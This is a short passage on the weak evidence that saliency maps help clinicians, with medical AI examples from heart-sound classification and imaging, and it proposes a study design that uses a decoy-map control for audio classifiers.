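In *Are Artificial Intelligence Models Listening Like Cardiologists?*, Alrabie and Barnawi (2025) added an attention mechanism to a heart-sound classifier, and the reported overlap between its Grad-CAM maps and the regions marked by specialists rose from 75.7% to 82.0%. This overlap measures plausibility, and nobody used the maps to diagnose a patient.

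Medical imaging doesn't have much more evidence from use. The review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies, none of which tested whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions. Seven radiologists assessed saliency maps for *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) and complained that the highlights were too broad and often in the wrong place. Five of them distrusted the model completely, and the other two leaned towards distrusting it.

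A study of whether maps improve decisions about audio would need at least three groups: one that gets the recording and the classifier's score, one that also gets the map, and one that gets a decoy instead of the map, such as the map of a classifier with random weights. The decoy is needed because any highlight could improve decisions, since a bright patch makes people listen to the recording again. The study should include recordings that the classifier mislabels, because a map that makes an examiner more confident helps only when the classifier is right.
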